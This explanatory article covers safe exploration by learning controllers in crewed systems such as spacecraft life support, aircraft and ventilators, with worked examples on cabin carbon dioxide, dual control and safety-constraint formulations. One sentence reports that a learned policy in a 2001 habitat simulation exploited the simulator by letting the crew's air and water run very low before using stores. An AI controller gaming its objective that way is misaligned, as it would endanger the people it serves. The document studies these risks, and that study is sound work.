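# Safe exploration by learning controllers in life support, aircraft and other systems with people aboard

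## Why a life-support controller might need to learn while it runs

In machine learning and control engineering, safe exploration means letting a system learn by trial and error without serious harm along the way. Spacecraft cabins, airliners and hospital ventilators depend on controllers, which are rules that turn measurements into commands. Engineers normally fix these rules before the machine carries or treats anyone. A learning controller revises its own rule from data, and some of the most informative data come from commands whose results nobody can fully predict.

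Work on space habitats produced an early, compact argument for letting a controller learn in service, while it is in use with people aboard. Understanding the argument requires some background in life support and control.

### What a life-support system does

A spacecraft's life-support system supplies the crew with breathable air and clean water, keeps temperature and humidity tolerable, and deals with waste. On the International Space Station, much of this is done by recycling. NASA's *Environmental Control and Life Support Systems (ECLSS)* (2025) describes the process. One system distils urine, purifies it together with moisture condensed from the cabin air, and recovers about 90% of the station's water. Another splits some of that water into hydrogen and oxygen, and the oxygen goes to the cabin. A third removes carbon dioxide and trace contaminants from the air. A reactor can then combine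 the hydrogen with the carbon dioxide to make more water and methane, which is vented overboard.

Short flights recycle less. The Orion capsule, which carried four people on a ten-day lunar flight in April 2026, brought its oxygen, nitrogen and water in tanks, according to Lockheed Martin's *Surviving Deep Space* (2026).

*Unveiling the System-of-Systems Complexity in Regenerative ECLSS* (Chen, Reuland and colleagues, 2025) shows how the parts of the International Space Station's life-support system depend on one another. Fans draw cabin air across a cold heat exchanger, where moisture condenses. A separator sends the water to be purified, and the cooler, drier air goes on to the equipment that removes carbon dioxide. If the cooling unit in the station's Node 3 module fails, operators must also shut down the air-cleaning equipment there, because it has no other direct source of airflow.

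The crew's demands also vary through the day. NASA's *Environmental Control & Life Support System (ECLSS)*, a technical brief on the agency's health standard for spaceflight, gives the example of seven astronauts. They consume about 5.4 kg of oxygen a day at rest, and about 7.6 kg, or 40% more, if each exercises for two hours. Whatever the crew does, the standard requires the one-hour average pressure of carbon dioxide to stay at or below 3 millimetres of mercury (mmHg).

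### Feedback control, with a cabin's air as the example

Engineers use feedback to hold a quantity steady while people, weather or worn equipment disturb it. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* (2017), a textbook chapter, explains the idea with a household thermostat. A sensor measures the room temperature, and the thermostat compares it with the temperature the resident has chosen (the setpoint) and turns the furnace on or off. The plant is the physical system under control, here the house and its furnace. A command is whatever the controller sends to the plant. The plant's state is the set of quantities that, together with the commands and any disturbances, determine what happens next.

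The station has such a loop for oxygen. An analyser measures the oxygen in the cabin, and a computer can use the reading to command a valve assembly to let in more. Chen and colleagues note that ground controllers usually manage this themselves.

Feedback can greatly reduce the effect of a disturbance. In the textbook chapter's simplified cruise control, a 1% hill slows a car by 5 miles an hour if the controller ignores the speedometer. With feedback, the hill's effect is 101 times smaller. But too strong a correction makes the loop unstable, much as a microphone squeals when someone turns the amplifier up too far, so the strength has to suit the system being controlled.

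A small model of cabin air, with round numbers chosen for illustration, shows what happens when the plant changes. Let p be the pressure of carbon dioxide in mmHg and u the fan speed of the scrubber (the device that removes the gas), from 0 to 1. The crew's breathing adds g = 1 mmHg an hour. The scrubber removes k × u × p an hour, where k measures how well it works and equals 1 when it is clean. So

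dp/dt = g − k·u·p

and the pressure settles where the two terms cancel, at p = g/(k·u). At half speed that is 2 mmHg, which can serve as the setpoint.

If dust clogs the scrubber's inlet and k falls to 0.8, the pressure climbs to 2.5 mmHg with the fan held at half speed. A feedback controller that adds 5 percentage points of fan speed for every 0.1 mmHg above the setpoint stops the climb at about 2.16 mmHg. The standard remedy for the remaining error is to add a term that accumulates it over time. Even then, each increase in fan speed removes a fifth less carbon dioxide than it did when the designers chose the rule.

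The feedback described so far changes the command but not the rule that produces it, whereas learning changes the rule. A learning controller could use logged pressures and fan speeds to estimate that k is now 0.8, then raise its baseline speed from 50% to 62.5%.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program improves how it acts by trying actions and scoring the results. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on the subject, Sutton and Barto equate the "agent" with the control engineer's controller, the "environment" with the plant, and an "action" with a command. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. After each action the learner receives a single number, the reward, and it tries to find the policy that collects the largest total reward over time. The total matters because effects can arrive late.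 For example, slowing the scrubber fan saves power at once but leaves the crew with worse air an hour later. Nobody tells the learner which action is best, so it must sometimes explore, which means taking an action that does not currently look best.

A learner can set targets for conventional controllers instead of driving the hardware directly. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, the learner picks target temperatures and stirring rates for a bioreactor (a vat of bacteria that make useful chemicals), and conventional controllers work the heaters and motors to reach those targets. A life-support learner could likewise choose targets for controllers that already work.

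### The argument of 2001

In 2001 Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Subramanian (two researchers at NASA's Johnson Space Center and one at Rice University) argued in *Distributed, Autonomous Control of Space Habitats* that life support would need controllers of this kind, even though earlier control software had worked. In a previous NASA test, four people had lived for 91 days in a sealed habitat, with wheat in a separate chamber to renew the air and provide food. Software moved gases between the two chambers around the clock for 73 days with minimal human help. The three researchers thought existing techniques could easily handle routine control of life support.

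Programmers had written the control software's procedures by hand, so even small changes to the hardware or goals required expensive reprogramming. Routine sensor recalibration meant stopping the software, changing its parameters and restarting it.

The case they made for learning can be set out as four premises:

1. The plant changes. Filters clog and other components degrade, while the crew and the crops adapt. Some of the changes are slow and some abrupt.
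2. The controller must therefore learn during operation. It has to track the changes from data, and it also has to experiment actively with improvements to itself.
3. People are aboard, so every adaptation must stay within guaranteed margins of safety.
4. Only some learning algorithms qualify: those that accept limits set by engineers and that model their own uncertainty, so as to avoid risky experiments.

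The space station illustrates the first premise. Chen and colleagues report that as its heat exchangers age, they let water droplets into the ducts, at first occasionally and then more often and for longer, and the cabin may no longer hold its temperature setpoint. Debris collects in the water separators, whose performance declines nonlinearly. The crew also changes the system, because weightlessness makes their bones lose calcium, which passes into their urine. According to NASA's technical brief, calcium sulfate then built up inside the station's urine processor. Engineers first lowered the share of water it recovered, and later changed the chemicals that treat the urine so they could raise it again.

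In that episode people did the adapting, with help from the ground. Under the second premise the controller does it, and distance is one reason to want this. *From Space to Street* (Vera, 2025) reports that a crew on Mars would face communication delays of up to 20 minutes each way and blackouts of up to two weeks. Engineers on Earth therefore could not retune a misbehaving air loop in real time. Kortenkamp and colleagues considered a similar situation in BIO-Plex, a planned five-chamber test habitat that was to run without ground staff monitoring it.

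The second premise also involves two different tasks. A controller can track a clogging filter using data from ordinary operation. To experiment with improvements, it has to issue commands that it would not otherwise have issued, and those commands could endanger the crew.

The third premise covers all adaptations, including every intermediate version of the controller as well as the final one. A controller that performs excellently only after a few hours of foul air therefore doesn't satisfy it. The premise also requires the margins to be guaranteed, which is a stricter standard than being likely to hold.

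The fourth premise follows from the two before it, and its two conditions serve different purposes. In the cabin model, suppose the learner proposes to save power by running the fan at 40%. If the scrubber is clean, the pressure settles at 2.5 mmHg, within the crew's 3 mmHg limit. If k has fallen to 0.8, the pressure settles at about 3.1 mmHg and breaks the limit. To judge which outcome to expect, the controller needs some account of which values of k remain plausible. It also needs the limit, because otherwise it would have no basis for treating 3.1 as worse than 2.5.

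Kortenkamp and colleagues also required that people be able to inspect what the system has learned and to instruct it. They left open how far safe experimentation on the real plant can go, how much of it simulation can replace, and whether learning should ever be turned off. Their experiments all ran on a simplified simulation of a habitat.

### Which other systems fit the argument

The four premises mostly apply outside space too. An aircraft grows lighter as it burns fuel, and ice or damage can change how it handles. A car brakes differently with worn tyres, a full load or a wet road. A building's heating and ventilation must cope with dirty filters and a changing number of occupants, though the occupants can usually leave. A medical ventilator pushes air into the lungs of someone who cannot breathe unaided, so the patient is part of the system being controlled, and the lungs may stiffen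 or recover within hours. The time available to correct a mistake may range from seconds for an aircraft near the ground to hours for the air in a large cabin.

An uncrewed robot usually lacks the third premise. Sutton and Barto describe one that collects empty drink cans around an office. If it goes on searching with a low battery it may run flat, and then someone has to rescue and recharge it. The penalty is a reward of −3, against +1 for each can, and the learning carries on. Many reinforcement learning tasks come in episodes of this sort, with a reset after each failure. The 2001 habitat simulation had a reset too: when the simulated crew ran out of air, water or food, the learner lost 10,000 points and a new mission began. A real drone may be destroyed, which is expensive, but its owner can buy another. (A drone over a crowd is a different matter.)

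*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the problem its place in the AI safety literature by listing "safe exploration" among five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. Its running example is a cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. A sizable literature on safe exploration already existed, and the paper called it arguably the most studied of the five problems. Kortenkamp and colleagues had asked nearly the same question about "safe experimentation" fifteen years earlier.

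Amodei and colleagues ask that exploratory actions not lead to harmful or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploring. This condition allows some harm in exchange for knowledge, which the 2001 argument rules out once people are aboard.

Amodei and colleagues also explain why a list of forbidden actions may not be enough. A robot helicopter can have a hard-coded override that makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance. But they argue that a power grid run by a learning controller could probably fail in too many ways to list. Life support seems more like the grid, because a fault in a cooler can shut down the air cleaning.

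## What counts as an experiment on a running system

Kortenkamp and colleagues wanted life-support controllers to experiment actively while the habitat was running. A command counts as an experiment, or exploration, if the controller chooses it partly for the information it will yield. A practical test is to compare the command with the one the controller would compute if it could not use the result later, and to count any difference as exploration.

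Several other activities look similar. The cabin-air model separates them:

| Activity | Example in the cabin | What reaches the fan |
|---|---|---|
| Passive adaptation | Re-estimate the scrubber's effectiveness k from last week's readings | Commands chosen for control alone |
| Control under uncertainty | Run the fan at 67% in case k is as low as 0.75 | A command chosen for safety |
| Learning in a simulator | Try 40% in a computer model | Nothing |
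| Learning from logs | Fit a new rule to last year's records | Nothing new |
| Shadow running | A new controller computes 40% while the old one holds 50% | The old controller's 50% |
| Exploration | Run at 40% for an hour to see where the pressure goes | A command chosen partly to learn |

Passive adaptation can still endanger a crew, because a wrong estimate of k leads to a wrong fan speed.

In shadow running, the new controller receives live measurements and computes commands, but the existing controller keeps driving the plant. Engineers can look for software crashes, absurd commands and disagreements between the two controllers. They can also check how well the new controller predicts the effect of the old one's commands. Shadow running suits operators whose rules forbid learning in service, because the controller in charge does not change. But if the new controller computes a fan setting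 of 40% and the fan stays at 50%, nobody learns how the pressure would have changed at 40%. Every later command from the new controller also responds to cabin conditions that the old one has kept under control.

### Forms of exploration

The simplest form of experiment is to add randomness to the controller's actions. In their simulated habitat, Kortenkamp and colleagues had the learner choose a random action 10% of the time. In *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) call such methods undirected and warn that they may repeatedly select unsafe actions on real machines. Directed methods use the learner's past data to pick trials that are likely to be informative.

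A probing signal is a small, deliberate disturbance added to the commands, such as raising and lowering the fan speed by 2 percentage points every ten minutes. Engineers know the pattern, so they can look for it in the pressure. Flight-test engineers have used probing signals on real aircraft.

A setpoint trial changes the fast controller's target but not the controller itself. Kortenkamp and colleagues suggested learning which series of setpoints takes a habitat most efficiently from its waking mode to its sleeping mode. *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026) describes a method for when the best operating point is unknown. It picks commands that both bring the plant closer to the predicted best point and reduce uncertainty about where that point is.

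A learner can also change the parameters of its policy. Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017), in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*, found that adding noise to the parameters can produce more consistent behaviour than adding it to each action, because a policy with altered parameters responds the same way whenever the system is in the same state. The drawback on a crewed system is that one altered parameter can change the commands in many states at once, including states that engineers had not considered.

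### Dual control

In 1960 the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum described the problem of dual control, in which each command both steers the plant towards its goal and tests the plant so that later commands can be better. Rantzer's lecture *Dual Control Revisited* gives the example of an antenna that has to point at a target. The signal's strength shows how far off the antenna is, but not on which side. The controller has to move the antenna to find out, and may lose some signal while doing so.

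Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, strip the problem down to one equation:

y = θu + e

Suppose the measured response to a command u is y = θu + e, where θ is the unknown strength of the command's effect and e is random noise with a variance of 1. Let P be the variance that expresses the controller's uncertainty about θ. After one command and one measurement, P becomes P/(1 + Pu²). If P starts at 1, a command of 1 cuts it to 0.5 and a command of 2 cuts it to 0.2. A command of 0 leaves it at 1, however many times the controller repeats it.

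Most controllers ignore this second effect and act as if their current estimate were correct, a policy called certainty equivalence. Wang and colleagues show that certainty equivalence can still be the best choice for a given step, even when the command affects what the controller learns, if the expected future cost does not depend on the command. An exact dual controller would have to track both the plant's state and its own uncertainty. According to *Reinforcement Twinning with Twin-Guided Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (2026), this is tractable only for relatively small problems.

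Uncertainty sometimes favours smaller commands rather than bolder ones. *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1976) compared five approximate rules on a two-step problem in which the effect of the command, b, was unknown. A large first command gives a better estimate of b, which is a reason to probe, but it also makes the next state harder to predict, which is a reason for caution. Caution outweighed probing in six of the paper's seven cases. In one of those six, the certainty-equivalent rule opened with a command of 2.53, while the best opening was 1.63.

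The seventh case had the opposite result. The initial estimate of b was zero, so four of the five rules sent no first command, learned nothing about b, and had an average cost of 24.10. The fifth rule, which took the value of future information into account, sent a first command of 2.40 and had an average cost of 18.70. The best possible first command gave 17.60.

Caution can also reinforce itself. DTU Compute's *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025), a set of course slides, describes a "turn-off phenomenon" in which a controller that is unsure of its command's effect sends weaker commands, which yield less information and so increase its uncertainty. According to the slides, such controllers are unsuitable for plants whose parameters generally vary with time. Life-support systems are plants of this kind.

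### Why passive data can fail

Let x be how far the cabin's carbon dioxide pressure stands above its setpoint, and u how far the fan runs below its baseline speed. For small deviations over a short step,

next x = a·x + b·u

where a is the fraction of the deviation that would remain if the fan stayed at its baseline, and b is the effect of slowing the fan. Suppose the controller always sets u = −Kx, where K is a fixed gain (a capital, to keep it apart from the scrubber's k). Then

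next x = (a − bK)·x

and the records can reveal only the combination a − bK.

With six-minute steps, a clean scrubber and the feedback rule described earlier, a is 0.95, b is 0.2 and K is 0.5, so each deviation shrinks to 0.85 of its size at every step. The same happens with a = 1.00 and b = 0.30, or with a = 0.90 and b = 0.10. The learner cannot distinguish these three plants while K stays at 0.5, even though the fan is three times as strong in the second as in the third. At a gain of 2, deviations would shrink to 0.55, 0.40 and 0.70 of their size per step, respectively.

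Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, work through the same case and point out that knowing the controller's gain does not help. Random disturbances don't help either, because when they change the pressure, the fan speed changes in step with it.

One solution is to switch between two gains. If each deviation shrinks to 0.85 of the previous one with K = 0.5 and to 0.75 with K = 1, then b must be 0.10/0.5 = 0.2, and a must be 0.95. Another solution is to add a probing signal d, so that u = −Kx + d. The next deviation then contains the extra term b·d, from which the learner can estimate b separately.

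The learner can also do without either if it already knows a. In the cabin model, knowing the physics helps in a similar way, because a and b both depend on k: a = 1 − 0.05k and b = 0.2k. The observed 0.85 then equals 1 − 0.15k, so k must be 1. This works only if the assumed physics is right. More generally, Gustavsson and colleagues found that standard methods estimate a plant correctly in several feedback arrangements, so a running controller does not always spoil the data.

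Controlling a plant well can make it harder to learn about. *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems* (2022) analyses plants where running the best possible policy yields too little information to identify the parameters. Bartos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards*, note that a learner's estimates can stop improving if it always applies the best controller for its current estimates. Adding random noise is a common remedy, but it also disturbs the plant in ways that ordinary operation already covers. Their method instead reduces the penalty on states and commands for which past data are thin. In simulations of an aircraft's pitch and of a drone, it needed less data to learn than the alternatives.

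### What a trial is worth

Suppose a scrubber has a setting that uses 0.2 kW less power, and engineers give it a 60% chance of keeping the air clean enough. Over a 180-day mission the setting would save

0.2 kW × 24 hours × 180 days = 864 kWh

The controller keeps the new setting if the trial succeeds and goes back to the old one if it fails. The expected saving is therefore 0.6 × 864, or about 518 kWh, minus any energy the trial uses. The information is valuable because the controller can go back. Adopting the setting without checking the result would carry a 40% chance of inadequate air for six months.

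The expected saving also depends on the time left. With ten days to go, it is about 29 kWh for the same trial. *Robust exploration in linear quadratic* (2019) states the general principle that reducing uncertainty has no value in itself, so exploration should target what matters for the goal.

On an uncrewed machine, an operator could measure the loss from a failed trial in kWh, as with the gain. If each failure lost 1,296 kWh, the 40% chance of failure would exactly cancel the expected gain of 518 kWh. Harm to a crew can't be measured this way, and the 2001 argument requires guaranteed margins in any case. The expected gain therefore counts in favour of a trial only if the trial meets those margins. If a ground test could settle the question equally well, a trial aboard would add risk without saving more energy.

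### Must the controller experiment?

*Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (Ho, August 2026) gives the clearest reason to doubt that a learning controller must explore. It studies a plant in which the next state is ax + u plus a disturbance no larger than 1. The controller knows only that a lies between −Δ and Δ, and it has to keep the worst peak as low as possible. For a crew, the worst peak is a better measure than average cost. Ho proves that the lowest peak any controller can guarantee is 1 + Δ, and the controller that achieves it never explores. It keeps track of which values of a fit the data and acts on the midpoint of that range. A deliberate probe does harm here, because the plant can amplify it before the controller can use the result.

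In Ho's problem, however, the controller knows exactly what its command does. Rantzer (2026), in *Minimax optimal dual control*, considers the opposite case, in which a is known and b is not, and notes that nobody can study b without activating the input. The paper's controller adds randomness to its commands when the data are insufficient and stops once they suffice. In a simulated example, it does nothing for three steps, randomises its command for one step, and then learns b quickly. The case for experimenting is much stronger when the unknown is how the plant responds to commands than when it is how the plant behaves on its own. Even then, a controller may be able to get the information from another source.

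**Natural variation** is enough to reveal how a system responds if something other than the usual feedback moves the command. For example, a crew may change the setpoint at bedtime, or an operator may override the fan. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives an example in which engineers who know the controller's gain can recover the plant's parameters if the setpoint or a disturbance varies.

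When a clogging filter lowers k to 0.8 in the cabin model, the pressure settles at about 2.16 mmHg with the fan at 58%. A clean scrubber would give exactly the same readings if the crew produced 25% more carbon dioxide. To tell the two apart, the controller needs a period in which the crew's output is steady while the fan speed or the pressure changes. Suppose a new night-time setpoint raises the product of speed and pressure from 1.25 to 1.5. The pressure then starts to fall at 0.20 mmHg an hour if the scrubber is clogged, and at 0.25 if it is clean. The difference is small, but if the filter clogs over months, the controller has many nights to measure it. If the filter blocks within an hour, the controller can't wait for night, and a brief deliberate change of fan speed may be the quickest way to identify the cause.

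A simulator is enough when it includes the effect being studied and engineers have checked it against the plant. Simulators also help rule out bad ideas with little effort. But a learning controller will use any strategy the simulator permits. In the 2001 habitat simulation, one learned policy prolonged the mission by letting the crew's air and water run very low before drawing on the stores.

**Ground twins** may be duplicate hardware or computer models that engineers keep matched to the real plant. Engineers can run a duplicate scrubber at any speed because nobody is breathing its air, and these tests answer most questions about the design. They cannot show how much dust has collected in the scrubber aboard. *Reinforcement Twinning* presents a method for working with imperfect computer twins. The method still needs trials on the physical system, both to improve the policy and to correct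 the twin.

Logged data are enough when past commands varied in the relevant conditions. Kortenkamp and colleagues proposed improving control plans from records of earlier runs. However, more data cannot make up for a lack of variation. Ten years of records under one fixed gain are no better for separating a from b than one day of records.

Models, logs and simulators may not show how a fan will behave at a speed nobody has used in service. Suppose the fan has never run above 70%, and an emergency might call for 90%. The cabin model assumes that the scrubber removes gas in proportion to fan speed, but at 90% the air might pass through the scrubber too fast, or the motor might overheat. The logs contain no such case, and a simulator would only reproduce its designers' assumption. Engineers could have tested 90% before the crew boarded, and they can still test it on a duplicate on the ground,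 but neither test would show whether this fan can still manage that speed after years of wear.

A trial aboard may not safely establish whether a device is healthy. In *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, Saligrama (2026) analyses a device in which each command uses up thermal headroom if the device is worn, and none if it is healthy. Until the controller has good evidence that the device is healthy, it has to stay within what a worn one could bear. This limits the total evidence it can collect, however long it waits. But the evidence it needs grows with the length of the mission, because Saligrama requires a lower risk of error over a longer run. No controller that meets the safety requirement can then get the full benefit of a healthy device.

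Safe exploration is more feasible when the controller can repeat a safe test without using up the margin. In Saligrama's braking example, the hardest braking is both safe and informative, so the controller can learn while operating. A fan motor that cools fully between short bursts would resemble the brakes, while one that loses a little of its remaining life with every burst would resemble the worn device.

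## What an engineer's limit promises

The 2001 argument is that learning algorithms should accept limits set by engineers. These limits can take several forms, and some allow serious harm to a crew even when they are never broken.

The table gives each form as a formula. At step t, pₜ is the cabin's carbon dioxide pressure in mmHg, uₜ is the fan speed, wₜ is the amount of a stored supply used, rₜ is the reward, and cₜ is the cost, a number that measures harm. The mission has n steps. Pr means probability, and E means the probability-weighted average over all possible outcomes.

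| Form | Formula | In the cabin |
|---|---|---|
| Command | L ≤ uₜ ≤ H | The fan runs at between 30% and 100% |
| Rate of command | −v ≤ uₜ − uₜ₋₁ ≤ v | The fan changes by at most 10 percentage points a step |
| State | pₜ ≤ 3 for every t | The pressure never exceeds 3 mmHg |
| Exposure | average of p over any hour ≤ 3 | The pressure may exceed 3 mmHg briefly |
| Store | w₁ + … + wₙ ≤ W | The crew use no more absorbent canisters than they carry |
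| Probability | Pr(pₜ > 3 for some t) ≤ δ | The chance of ever exceeding 3 mmHg is at most δ |
| Expected cost | E[c₁ + … + cₙ] ≤ B | Minutes above 3 mmHg average at most B per mission |
| Penalty | maximise E[sum of (rₜ − λcₜ)] | Each minute above 3 mmHg loses λ points |

### The cabin used in the examples

From here on, the example uses more realistic figures. The cabin holds 100 cubic metres of air at 295 K (about 22 °C) and a crew of four. NASA's technical brief *Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* (2023) puts one person's output at 1.04 kg of carbon dioxide a day, including half an hour of hard exercise. The setpoint stays at 2 mmHg, and the illustrative ceiling is 3 mmHg.

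One mmHg is 133.3 pascals, so by the ideal gas law each mmHg of carbon dioxide in this cabin corresponds to

133.3 × 100 / (8.314 × 295) ≈ 5.44 moles, or about 239 g

The crew produce 4.16 kg of carbon dioxide a day, or 173 g an hour. With no scrubbing, that raises its pressure by about 0.725 mmHg an hour, which the earlier model rounded up to 1. Starting from 2 mmHg, the cabin reaches the ceiling after about 83 minutes (239/173 hours).

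The speed of the rise depends heavily on what the crew are doing. By NASA's figures, a sleeping astronaut gives off about 0.46 g a minute and one exercising hard about 5 g, so the same rise takes 131 minutes if all four are asleep and 12 minutes if all four are exercising hard.

### Commands and states

Command limits are the easiest to enforce because a controller can check them before sending a command, without knowing how the plant will respond. But obeying them doesn't guarantee safe air. If the scrubber fails, carbon dioxide reaches 3 mmHg in 83 minutes at any permitted fan speed. A rate limit protects the motor from abrupt changes but can slow the response to an emergency. At 10 percentage points per six-minute step, the fan needs half an hour to go from 50% to 100%.

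A state limit applies to the air itself, but is harder to check in advance. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes explicit constraints, which a program can check with a formula, from implicit ones, which it has to learn to check. Keeping the fan speed below 100% is an explicit constraint. Keeping carbon dioxide below 3 mmHg for the next hour is an implicit one, because whether a fan speed of 40% is enough depends on how clogged the scrubber is.

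A plant can also be within its state limits when it is too late to keep it there. In the 2001 habitat simulation of Kortenkamp and colleagues, if the air processor got less than a quarter of a unit of energy in any hour, it produced no clean air until it had received more than that for three hours in a row. The mission ended if the crew were short of air for more than three hours. With no air in store, one hour of too little energy meant four hours without clean air, so the mission was lost from the first hour. Engineers therefore also need to know which states are recoverable, meaning a backup controller could still keep the plant within its limits.

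The measurements can also be misleading. NASA's brief mentions local build-ups of carbon dioxide that fixed sensors do not measure, so an astronaut in a poorly ventilated corner may breathe worse air than the controller's reading suggests.

### Exposure, and NASA's limits for cabin air

In its current standard for human spaceflight, NASA (2026) keeps the one-hour average limit of 3 mmHg for carbon dioxide, but only for normal operation. Each spaceflight programme sets its own limits for abnormal conditions, since they depend on factors such as the length of exposure and the crew's access to medical care.

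A limit on the one-hour average allows peaks, since twenty minutes at 6 mmHg and forty at 1.5 mmHg average 3. The average also rises later than the pressure itself. If scrubbing stops at 2 mmHg, the pressure passes 3 mmHg after 83 minutes, but the average over the previous hour passes it only after 113 minutes, when the pressure is already about 3.4. The example cabin's ceiling applies at every moment, so it is stricter than NASA's limit.

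Air that meets NASA's 3 mmHg limit for carbon dioxide can still cause headaches. NASA previously accepted limits of 3.8 to 7.5 mmHg. It then analysed records from 49 astronauts on the space station, 19 of whom had reported headaches. Keeping the risk of a headache below 1% would require a seven-day average below 2.5 mmHg, and NASA chose 3 mmHg to keep the incidence below 1.4%. The station does not always meet this limit. Its typical range is 2.3 to 5.3 mmHg, according to *Carbon dioxide as a multisystem threat in long duration spaceflight* (Evans, 2025).

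For most contaminants other than carbon dioxide, NASA sets several limits, each for a different length of exposure, from one hour to 1,000 days. NASA removed carbon dioxide from the tables of these limits because it did not fit the method used to set them, and manages it according to its expected effects on health and performance.

The standard uses different forms of limit for different quantities:

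| Quantity | NASA's limit |
|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | One-hour average of at most 3 mmHg |
| Inspired oxygen, lower limit | One-hour average of at least 127 mmHg, and never below 122 |
| Total pressure | Above 34.5 kPa and at most 103 kPa |
| Rate of pressure change | At most 93 kPa a minute, for changes larger than 6.9 kPa |
| Humidity after landing | 24 hours at 75–85%, 12 hours at 85–95%, 8 hours above 95% |
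| Martian dust | Average of 0.1 mg per cubic metre, with a recommended peak of 10 |

The oxygen and dust limits each combine an average with an extreme value, so a short, severe exposure can violate the limit even when the average is acceptable. The carbon dioxide requirement has no peak value.

### Alarms inside the limits

An alarm helps only if it leaves enough time to act. The standard requires an alert when carbon dioxide, oxygen, pressure, temperature or humidity is outside safe limits. For trace organic compounds and for lunar or Martian dust, the alert must come while levels are still approaching the limit.

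Designers can set an earlier alarm for carbon dioxide too. In the example cabin with no scrubbing, an alarm at 2.5 mmHg leaves 41 minutes before carbon dioxide reaches the ceiling at the crew's average output, but only 6 minutes if all four crew members are exercising hard. A safety trip, which automatically disconnects an experimental controller, needs a margin for the same reason.

The space station's rules for a loss of cabin pressure deal with this by using time as well as pressure. Chen, Walker and Williams (2025), in *Enhancing Future Commercial Space Stations*, describe several layers. The station normally operates between 96.5 and 102.7 kPa, or about 724 to 770 mmHg. The software raises an alarm if the pressure drops below a set threshold, and an emergency alarm if it has fallen by a certain amount and is falling too fast. The lowest allowable pressure is 490 mmHg, at which critical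 equipment stops working and the crew risk oxygen starvation. Computers, or the crew if necessary, work out how long the cabin has before it gets there:

reserve time = P × ln(490/P) / (dP/dt)

where P is the present pressure and dP/dt is its rate of change, which is negative during a leak. At 760 mmHg and a loss of 10 mmHg a minute, the reserve time is 33 minutes. When only 10 minutes remain, the crew must stop looking for the leak and retreat to a safe place. In this example that happens at about 559 mmHg. With a slower leak they could keep working until the pressure was closer to 490.

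### Stores that nobody can refill

Some spacecraft remove carbon dioxide with single-use canisters of lithium hydroxide, which the station carries as a backup. A trial that uses up a canister leaves the station with one fewer, even if the air stays clean throughout.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show how to turn a limit on a total into a limit on each step. The controller keeps track of what remains and rejects any step that would use more than that. If Rₜ is the number of canisters left,

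Rₜ₊₁ = Rₜ − wₜ, with wₜ ≤ Rₜ at every step

This rule alone would let a learner use the last canister on the second day of a six-month mission. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an electric car whose battery must last until the next charging station, but a spacecraft far from Earth may have nowhere to restock. Engineers therefore have to subtract planned use and an emergency reserve from the supply before allotting any to trials. With 40 canisters aboard, 24 for planned use and 12 in reserve, the learner could use four in trials.

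Apollo 13 shows why the reserve matters. After an explosion in 1970, three astronauts had to live for four days in a lunar module supplied for two people for two days, so they needed three times the planned life support. According to NASA's brief, carbon dioxide rose to 14.9 mmHg. The command module's spare canisters were the wrong shape, so the crew adapted them with plastic bags, tape and a suit hose, and the level dropped to 1 mmHg.

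### The chance of ever breaking a limit

A probability means little until engineers say what period it covers. Suppose each trial has a 0.001 chance of breaking the ceiling. Over 1,000 independent trials, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

Keeping the total to 1% would require a chance of about 0.00001 per trial.

Trials aboard the same spacecraft may not be independent, because one wrong assumption about the scrubber could affect them all. Even so, the chance of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the individual chances. Ten trials, each with a 0.1% chance of failure, have at most a 1% chance of any failure, however closely the failures are linked.

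*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) points out that meeting a probability limit on average over time is necessary but not sufficient for staying safe throughout a run. For example, a controller that exceeds a safety ceiling exactly once in every 200-step run is safe at 99.5% of steps, but none of its runs is safe throughout.

Small probabilities are also hard to demonstrate. NASA's standard requires each programme to show in ground tests, with 95% confidence, that its procedures carry less than a 4% risk of decompression sickness, an illness that can follow a drop in pressure. One standard statistical method requires 74 exposures without a case. A Bayesian method, which combines the results with a prior assumption, requires 47. By the first method, showing that a cabin trial has a failure chance below 0.001 would take 2,995 trials without a failure. Nobody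 could run that many trials aboard to find out whether the first was acceptable, so most of the evidence has to come from ground tests and models of the plant.

### Budgets for expected cost

Reinforcement learning researchers often express safety as a budget. A Markov decision process is the field's standard mathematical description of a task: a set of states and actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a cost for each step and a budget B for the total. The learner then has to

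maximise E[r₁ + … + rₙ] subject to E[c₁ + … + cₙ] ≤ B

Wachi and colleagues call this one of the most popular formulations. It is convenient because the cost has the same mathematical structure as the reward, so methods for predicting total reward can also predict total cost.

The weakness of this limit is that it applies to the expected cost. A trial that has a cost of 100 one time in a hundred, and zero otherwise, has an expected cost of 0.01 × 100 = 1 and meets a budget of 1. If the cost is the number of minutes above the ceiling, one minute on every mission counts the same as 100 minutes on one mission in a hundred, even though the crew on that one mission gain nothing from the other 99.

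Many versions also discount the future, so later harm counts for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per six-minute step, harm a day from now counts about 9% as much as harm now. A trial that slowly ruins the air could therefore be scored as doing little harm.

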